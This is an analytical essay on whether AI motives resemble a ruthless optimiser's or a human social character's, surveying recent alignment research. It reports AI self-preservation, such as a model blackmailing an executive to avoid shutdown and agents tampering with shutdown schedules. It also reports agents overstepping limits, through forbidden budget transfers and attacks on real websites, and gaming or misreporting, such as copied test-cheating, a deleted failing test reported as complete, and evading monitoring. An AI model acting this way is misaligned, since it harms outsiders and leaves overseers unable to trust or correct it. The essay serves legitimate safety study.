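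One of the post's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. The author estimated that about a sixth of them include an unrequested command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. The author added that the account can be correct even if malicious programmers are rare, because it predicts only that malicious answers will become more common than before the fine-tuning. The critic admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

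The reply is good, but the critic is right that successful predictions would be more convincing. A finding by Tan and colleagues gives reason to worry that explanations of this kind are too flexible. Training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some misalignment. They suggest that the model detects malign intent even in these answers. One could equally explain the result with a contrarian character who enjoys provoking people, and with enough imagination one can find a character to fit almost any result.

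### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can check some of this by looking at a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. Wang and colleagues built one from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text and looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

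Other work links the Assistant's good traits to pretraining. Anthropic's researchers describe a study by Lu and colleagues, which identified a direction in models' activity that tracks how Assistant-like a character is. The Assistant sits at one end, near helpful professionals. The same direction exists before post-training, so post-training appears to select a region of an existing space of characters. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, in which case this kind of research would miss whatever post-training adds.

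In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. By strengthening one of these features, they could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Fine-tuning models on human-written documents connected with the features did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. A defender of the persona account can say that a wicked answer in the Assistant's own voice is evidence that the Assistant is wicked, whereas a text about a villain is not. But Vetter and colleagues think the model-written phrasing of the questions and answers might also matter, and that effect would have little to do with character.

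### How coherent is the misaligned character?

If harmful fine-tuning gave the Assistant a villainous persona, one might expect that persona to be consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, and asked whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI.

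Copies trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports gave at least one harmful answer to 87–93% of the questions, and almost always identified with the misaligned AI. Copies trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively, but identified with the aligned AI every time. The insecure-code copy picked out its own answers 97% of the time when they were harmless, but only 14% of the time when they were very harmful.

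The persona selection model doesn't require a single consistent Assistant, so a mismatch between how a model describes itself and how it acts doesn't refute it. The character might be a hypocrite, as people often are. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some training data strengthens harmful conduct without changing how the model describes itself. Under either explanation, a model's statement that it is aligned is unreliable.

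Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to portray characters. They had models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people, using ratings from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers for the same person also became less consistent. The four models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so a general decline in ability is an unlikely explanation. The secure-code results show that ordinary fine-tuning causes part of the problem. Still, if a model's ability to portray characters can deteriorate, knowing which character a developer has selected is not enough to predict what the system will do.

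### Villains, rogue machines and paperclips

Human writing contains cruel people, people who love power, and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to keep the goal hidden, and then gave the user an ordinary, friendly answer.

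The researchers' opening words had already attributed a secret goal to Claude and left it to fill in which one, so its answer isn't evidence that it secretly wants paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that post-training would reward this goal. The network more likely gave this answer because misaligned AIs in well-known stories want paperclips. Bostrom's thought experiment is now part of the text from which models learn what AIs are like.

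The paperclip completion makes the boundary between the two baselines less clear. One reader of the post pointed out that characters don't have to be human-like, since paperclip maximisers are common enough in fiction for a model to learn to play one. A system could therefore take its motives from human culture, as the social baseline assumes, and end up with those of a ruthless optimiser.

Changing how training text portrays AI may reduce misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Marks and colleagues had drafted their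 post before this study appeared, so the study is closer to an independent test than most of their evidence. However, the models were small, and 9% is still well above zero.

Training a model to act like a good character can also lead it to act like a bad one. Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from the second film in the series. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model behaved like the evil Terminator. A developer who tested it only with other dates would not have seen this.

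Marks and colleagues also worry about resentment. If a model portrays the Assistant as someone people have forced to do menial work, it may portray the Assistant taking revenge. Training the model to deny having feelings could backfire by suggesting a character who is hiding them. They therefore recommend generally treating the Assistant as though its welfare mattered, whether or not it does.

### Is there agency outside the persona?

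Good character would make an assistant safe only if the character controlled what the system did. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions and acting to bring about preferred results. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The question is whether such scheming comes from the Assistant or from something else in the network.

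One possibility is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the network is an alien agent and the Assistant is a mask it wears for its own purposes. The network could drop the mask in an unusual enough situation, so years of good behaviour by the Assistant would be weak evidence of what the network would eventually do. In the opposing "operating system" picture, the network is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. The engine has no wish to control the Assistant, just as the laws of physics have no goals for people. Only the characters have agency, so making the Assistant good makes the system good.

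A language model could deceive its users while playing an honest character. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the system as a whole would still be deceptive. A test for dishonest characters might not detect this.

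There is little evidence for or against these pictures. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. They found no sign there of an agent with its own goals. This counts somewhat against the shoggoth picture, though an agent that was hiding would presumably also have continued the file.

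Another experiment is evidence against the network being a purely neutral engine. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offered it two tasks and said a coin toss would decide. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model then wrote the rest of the user's message, including the result of the toss. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model consistently favoured the task the Assistant preferred, while its pretrained predecessor typically gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. The network might have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits might have leaked into the other characters it plays.

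Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that most of a language model's agency comes from the characters it simulates. First, post-training may mainly draw out abilities the model already has, though studies disagree about how much it does so. Second, training tends to reuse what is already there, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can easily become an agent by reusing that ability.

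More reinforcement learning could weaken both reasons. In the shoggoth picture, an agent outside the characters would have more opportunity to form, so the Assistant's manners would become an even poorer guide. In the operating system picture, the engine would remain neutral but the Assistant could change. One commenter thought that training for long, difficult tasks might lead the Assistant to understand "honest" in a way that permitted convenient falsehoods, or to collect resources to be helpful and eventually want them for their own sake. The commenter also thought that the distinction between the network and the Assistant would break down. One author asked whether the result would descend from the Assistant but resemble nobody in the original text, like a forelimb that has evolved far from its ancestral form.

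If so, the operating system picture could remain true and stop being reassuring, because a character would still be in charge but people would no longer know what sort of character it was. Byrnes expects something similar, arguing that search will gradually displace imitation. One influence in the other direction is that new models are also trained on text about older ones. Each generation of assistants adds to the human record of what an AI assistant is like, which may give later models a familiar character to build on.

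### The argument from alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training produces human-like motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) reconstructs the main argument of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as follows. Present methods will give an AI a complicated set of strange drives that happened to produce high-scoring behaviour in training. An AI with such drives would most want a world that people would find almost worthless. A superintelligence could take over and create that world, so building one with present methods would end in disaster.

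The book also explains why such an AI would never be satisfied. An AI with many preferences would probably have at least one that is open-ended, which it could always satisfy a little more by using more matter and energy. Even if a single building could satisfy a hundred of its wishes, one wish for ever more of something would be enough to make it seek resources.

Carlsmith is unsure that the drives will be so strange. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection, which favoured genes that spread but gave people other desires, such as a taste for sugar. Carlsmith answers that natural selection could not have aimed human motives at spreading genes, because people had no concept of this until recently. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start shaping its conduct. This makes the concepts more likely to play a part in the model's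 motives, though a model can understand a concept without caring about it.

He also thinks pessimists use evidence unevenly, because they treat a chatbot's strange outburst as a sign that alignment is hard but don't treat the lack of more outbursts as a sign that it is easy. He argues that when current models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, it has mostly been for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or playing a familiar character. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

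Carlsmith nevertheless finds it plausible that current models have quite alien motives, and that more powerful ones will too. Some of the reasoning that models wrote out in experiments on scheming struck him as creepy. His main reply is therefore that a safe AI doesn't have to be very human-like.

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that people could trust to run the whole future from one that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue. He accepts that if an AI optimises the future as hard as it can, slightly wrong values could ruin everything. An AI that follows instructions mainly needs to refuse certain actions, such as deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown. In his example, one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts also agree in the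 dangerous situations it actually meets.

Carlsmith compares sorting actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones to recognising cats. Image classifiers usually recognise cats in new photographs, though they make mistakes that no person would make, especially on pictures designed to fool them. An AI with an imperfect concept of acceptable action may likewise sort most actions correctly. Producing the most cat-like image possible would be much harder, because a small error in the concept of a cat could determine the whole result. On this view, a rule against lying should filter out plans that involve lying rather than make honesty a quantity to maximise.

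The reply also weakens the point about open-ended wishes. An AI might want more resources and still not try to take over, because it dislikes the actions required more than it wants the resources, or because it fears the consequences of failing. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. This might be true of a vastly superior machine, but he is mainly concerned with less powerful systems that could help researchers make their successors safe.

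He concedes that the reply has several limits. An AI that pursues a long-term goal under a rule against lying may find a way to take power without technically lying. The AI may also give the rule too little weight when much is at stake, and giving it unlimited weight could make the AI useless. Alien concepts make these problems harder, because people cannot easily predict how such concepts will apply in a new situation. The reply also doesn't help with an AI that behaves well in training only to mislead its developers, because they could then learn nothing about its motives from its good record.

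The comparison with cats is also less reassuring about many correlated mistakes than about a single one. Carlsmith expects that if a few copies of an AI went rogue on unusual inputs, people could use the others to deal with them. This works if the copies fail separately, but copies of one model share the same concepts, so a situation in which schmonesty permits a takeover might affect them all at once. Carlsmith says relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous". If people ever have to do it, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

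## What experiments on AI agents show about the two baselines

An experiment can help decide between the baselines only if they lead people to expect different results. Four questions come closest to separating them.

| Question | Optimiser baseline | Social baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Do goals become more coherent as capability grows? | Yes, choices increasingly fit one set of goals | Not necessarily, since people's aims vary with role and situation |
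| Does self-preservation appear under many assigned goals? | Yes, wherever staying in operation helps | Mainly where the role or story suggests it |
| Does reinforcement learning erode scruples? | Yes, unless scruples earn a higher score | Only if it rewards conduct typical of a bad character, or outweighs what the model learned from people |
| Does behaviour follow that of peers? | Only where peers show what works | Yes, even where copying brings no advantage |

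These predictions are loose, because a model that learned from people might imitate a ruthless person, and a ruthless optimiser will behave well when misconduct doesn't serve its goals. Many results therefore favour one baseline only slightly. Suppose someone gives each baseline a 50% chance and then sees agents cheat in an experiment. If cheating had an 80% chance under the optimiser baseline and a 60% chance under the social baseline, the probability of the optimiser baseline rises only to about 57%.

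### Coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between many pairs of these events, presented in both orders, and looked for a utility function that would predict the answers.

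A utility function predicted models' choices better as the models got larger. Circular preferences, like those of the agent that kept paying to swap fruit, fell below 1% in the largest models. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

The models' growing coherence fits the optimiser baseline, but the content of their preferences suggests a human source. Larger models from different companies had more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. Larger models also tended to oppose gaining power by force more strongly, though a few capable ones did not.

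Other preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles goal preservation, which is on Bostrom's list, but people also dislike the thought of losing their deepest convictions. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

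The study measured what models chose when asked to answer "A" or "B", which may differ from what an agent does over hours of work. A consistently kind person also has coherent preferences, so coherence isn't evidence of ruthlessness.

### Systematic errors and incoherent ones

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. It splits a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that average.

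Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 12. Another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. They adapted this split to each kind of task.

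Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance between attempts. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and perhaps less so, though that trend was noisy.

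Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This inconsistency counts against assuming that a capable system will pursue a goal efficiently. It gives less support to the social baseline, because an inconsistent system may still have no scruples. It is compatible with the growing coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found, since a person can have stable tastes and still make different mistakes each time they fill in a long tax return.

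Two features of the study limit how much it should reassure optimists. Error-incoherence is a share of total error, so a larger model can make fewer errors of both kinds and still score higher. The tasks also had clear, correct targets. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent pursuit of it will come to dominate as models improve. Their main experiments did not test this possibility, which is close to Christiano's fear about the gap between scoring well and helping people.

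### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known evidence of self-preservation comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". Researchers placed models in a simulated company and gave them a reason to resist its decisions, such as a plan to replace them or a conflict with their assigned goal. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios. In one run, it read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

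The study's text, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), reports that models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do such things. It attributes the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, and adds that, at the time, Anthropic knew of no such cases in real use.

People who hold the optimiser baseline will say that blackmail made sense because a model cannot finish its work after it is replaced. Those who favour the social baseline will point out that the scenario resembles a thriller, with a secret affair and a threatened machine. Anthropic later favoured something like the social explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival.

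Tice and colleagues found that training small models on documents about misaligned AI made them less aligned, which makes this explanation more credible. But a model can learn a strategy as well as a character from stories about self-preserving machines. The company says newer models no longer show the behaviour. Training may have changed their motives, or it may only have taught them how to act in this kind of scenario.

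The blackmail scenarios therefore give little reason to favor one baseline over the other. They do show that a model that learned from people can still be willing to harm them.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used much less dramatic scenarios in *Instrumental Choices*. They had reason to be careful because earlier researchers had reported that models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish some maths problems, and a follow-up analysis had traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

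The experiment used seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included spending another team's budget without approval and tampering with a scheduled shutdown. Ten models attempted each of the eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. In the basic version, the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut.

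Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official procedure no longer works | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential language added to critical stakes | −0.5 |
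| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

The last row supports part of the case for instrumental convergence, because agents took permitted shortcuts less often when the shortcuts no longer helped. But when the official procedure was blocked, agents took the forbidden shortcut in only 37 of 210 runs. An optimiser whose only goal was to finish the task would have taken it whenever it could. Some agents may have lacked the skill, so the other 173 runs may not all be evidence of scruples.

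A few cases clearly showed restraint. When one task left a team 500 credits short, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, instead moved the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, agents had usually tried the official procedure first. That pattern and both reactions to the shortfall would be familiar in a human office.

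In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding agents of the policy also reduced how often they took the shortcut when the official procedure was blocked, from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. This suggests that the models gave the rule some weight, though an agent trying to avoid getting caught might react the same way.

Instructions can also make a model less scrupulous. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. A developer can apparently get behaviour close to that of the optimiser in the thought experiments by instructing a model to pursue a goal in this way.

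Overall, *Instrumental Choices* counts against the idea that today's agents are generally ruthless. It is a weaker test of the convergence thesis, which concerns a wide range of final goals, because every agent had the goal of finishing an assigned job. The tasks were also short, with no real users to harm. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, but they measured behaviour and could not observe motives.

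### Instrumental behaviour during reinforcement learning

Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to wear away the decency that models learn from people. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by testing OLMo-3-7B-Think, which has public versions from each stage of its post-training, at 16 points in that process. At each point, they gave the model the same 76 scenarios about matters such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning of this kind.

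The model gave such answers in 25% of scenarios after training on example responses, and in 38% after further training on which of two responses people or graders preferred. During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the rate reached 46% at step 200 and then fell to 12% in the final model. A larger version of OLMo started at 36% and ended at 22%, though the researchers call that result preliminary.

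The final drop is evidence against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always means more ruthlessness. The results up to step 200 alone would have supported that prediction. The height of the peak is uncertain, however, because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at step 200, little better than random guessing, compared with 88% for the final model.

The experiment also measured what a fairly small model wrote about a scenario, not how an agent acted when it had something to gain. Training on problems with checkable answers might have narrowed the model's style of reasoning without affecting any motive. Byrnes could add that his argument concerns far more search than this model received.

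Training that rewards cheating may have a different effect. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to game its tests during realistic reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes from recent evidence that reward hacking generalises easily.

An optimist about human-like motives can explain this in the same way as the misalignment that follows training on insecure code. On this persona account, the model takes on the character of someone who cheats on tests, and such a person is more likely to behave badly elsewhere. A pessimist can say that the model learned a general habit of getting its score by any means. The persona account fits better when the misconduct spreads to situations where it isn't rewarded. But it is not very reassuring for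 developers, because it implies that ordinary mistakes in their tests could damage a model's character.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The baselines differ most clearly over the influence of peers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass them all.

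The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer only for that test's input.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that showed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

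In the first round, when the file was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling teams that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty file but not the sentence.

A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three OpenAI models.

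| Model | No cheats shown | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently. Shown a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

#### Permission, method or score

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents might copy an accepted cheat. The cheat may suggest that the group permits cheating, or it may show agents a method that works. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed what the file said about it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, so approval clearly affected their behaviour.

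But disapproval did not stop the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Showing lone agents a working cheat without naming an author also raised cheating, from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling them it was a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. These results fit the idea that agents were picking up a useful method.

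Another explanation suits the optimiser baseline. An agent can infer from the word "accepted" what will earn a good result, and if it cares about results, it will use that information whether or not it cares about its teammates. This could explain why the sentence about acceptance led lone agents to cheat. It also fits an experiment in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty file. Agents that only wanted to be like their teammates would have submitted honest code and failed too.

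The effect of warnings is harder to explain as optimisation. When the file had no labels, 54 of 84 agents copied a cheat. When an honest teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 did. Every agent already had the rule in its instructions, and the message did not change which code would pass. An optimiser might have taken the message as a sign that it was being watched, but a social explanation seems at least as natural. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect.

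The effect of a teammate's warning depended heavily on its timing. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already officially approved it.

#### How far it spread

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was instructed to cheat. On the first problem, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

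The habit did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The models' parameters never changed, so these experiments cannot show what would happen if developers trained later models on the cheating agents' work.

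#### Social motivation without good values?

The results are consistent with the theory of appropriateness, in which people ask what someone like them does in a situation like this. Most of the agents behaved like the governor who takes bribes because earlier governors did. They had received a clear rule, but many abandoned it when their surroundings suggested that nobody took it seriously. An AI could therefore acquire a human sensitivity to norms but lack values firm enough to resist bad norms.

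However, "motivation" may be too strong a word. An agent can continue a pattern in its shared file without wanting anyone's approval, just as it can write in Spanish because the previous messages were in Spanish. The experiments are clearer evidence of social influence than of a social motive. They are also evidence of something like the pursuit of a passing result, and both tendencies could exist in the same model.

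Claude's refusal to cheat suggests that neither tendency is inevitable in language models, and Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain the refusal. The difference may not hold between the companies' models in general, since Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's own tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and the researchers supplied the first cheat in most experiments.

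### Obstacles on the real internet

Agents have also misbehaved where their actions could affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted improperly on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form. In others, it got around a limit on what it could access instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

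IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It is hard to think of a long-term goal this would serve. The model seems more likely to have been playing the part of a helpful witness, or just completing a web page.

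An AI agent that works around a limit fits MIRI's picture of a persistent agent that treats restrictions as obstacles, but it also resembles an employee who borrows a colleague's password to meet a deadline. These cases are evidence against the view that training on human text makes a model reliably respect boundaries, but they do little to show whether the model is an indifferent machine or is acting like a careless human character.

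More serious incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access and no cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a separate group of incidents in which models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed the instructions might have thought it was harming nobody. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make the real setting clearer, Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely.

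This is some of the better evidence for the optimiser baseline, because the model kept pursuing its task despite recognising a risk to outsiders. The rest of the record does not suggest a secret goal. According to Anthropic, the models in this second group of incidents kept to the exercises they were given, never hid their actions and sometimes tried to stop. They had also been told to attack something, so their conduct may not show how models behave in ordinary use.

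*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents seriously evaded monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions and seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. One agent removed a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then announced that the conversion was complete. Such behaviour is uncommon, but at these rates a company that ran 1,000 sessions a day could expect about 20 cases of each kind daily.

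### Tests that models recognise

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied made safe choices less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Critics of contrived scenarios usually worry about the opposite effect, that models will behave better when they suspect a test.

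The agents' behavior depended on what they thought the test was for. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model that thinks researchers are testing its persistence, for instance, may push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

This is consistent with either baseline. A model might be inferring which behaviour suits the situation or which behaviour the grader will reward. In both cases, a dramatic scenario such as the blackmail test may show more about how the model interprets the scenario than about what it would do when doing real work.

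Awareness of being tested seems to be affecting models' choices more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), examines results for Claude Mythos 5.2. The model's internal activity suggests that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The essay criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

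Realistic tasks help keep models from suspecting a test, but researchers cannot easily tell how much. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but the true number may be higher because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

### From current systems to more capable ones

Even a perfect record in these experiments leaves room for rare failures. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If the cases were independent, this result would be compatible with a cheating rate as high as 3.5% at the usual 95% level. That range is too wide to rule out serious harm from a system that runs millions of times or whose copies share the same weakness.

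A larger sample would narrow the range only for situations like those in the sample. None of these agents had a realistic chance of taking control of a country or escaping all human oversight. Tarsney's result suggests that the incentive to seek power is easiest to predict when an agent has such an opportunity, but researchers cannot safely offer a real one.

Extrapolating from trends is also risky, because the known trends point in different directions. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences and were less willing to accept changes to their values, but were also more averse to coercive power. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent over longer tasks. In the OLMo experiment, a trend reversed within one training run.

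Good behaviour may also become weaker evidence as models become more capable, because systems that understand their situation can scheme and simple ones cannot, as Byrnes argued about CoinRun. Bad behaviour does not lose value as evidence in the same way, though a misleading test can still provoke it.

Pessimists can misuse this asymmetry. If they count every failure as evidence of ruthlessness and every success as possible deception, no experiment could reassure them. Optimists can make a similar mistake by blaming every failure on a badly designed test or on the AI imitating a fictional character. Both sides could avoid this by recording their predictions before every experiment, as Vaid did for each hypothesis.

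A more informative experiment would test successive versions of one model as it receives more reinforcement learning, give them many unrelated goals, and vary what peers do independently of what earns a reward. If the optimiser baseline is right, versions with more training should increasingly ignore peers when copying them brings no advantage, and should protect their ability to act whatever their goal. If the social baseline is right, peers should still influence the later versions, and self-preservation should depend on the model's role. None of the studies described here combined all these conditions.

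## Burden of proof: how the choice of baseline changes the conclusion

Experiments have not yet settled which baseline is right, so much of the dispute is about who has to prove what. The side with the burden of proof must give positive reasons for its view, or the other side's view stands. In a debate, the burden determines who must give an argument. When someone is forming a belief, the nearest equivalent is the prior, the probability they give a claim before considering the evidence in question. In a decision, the burden falls on whoever must show something before an action can go ahead.

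The same person can answer these questions differently. A juror may think a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty and still vote to acquit, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The standard is that high because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one.

### Who owes an argument

In an online discussion of a post about AI training and deployment, one commenter put the burden of proof on "whoever wants to claim that AI will be fine by default". The commenter argued by analogy that although nobody has seen the surface of the farthest Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way, we can be very confident that it doesn't look like a map of the Earth, because that map is a tiny part of the range of possibilities. The commenter granted that nature does not pick planets at random from this range, but thought this hardly mattered.

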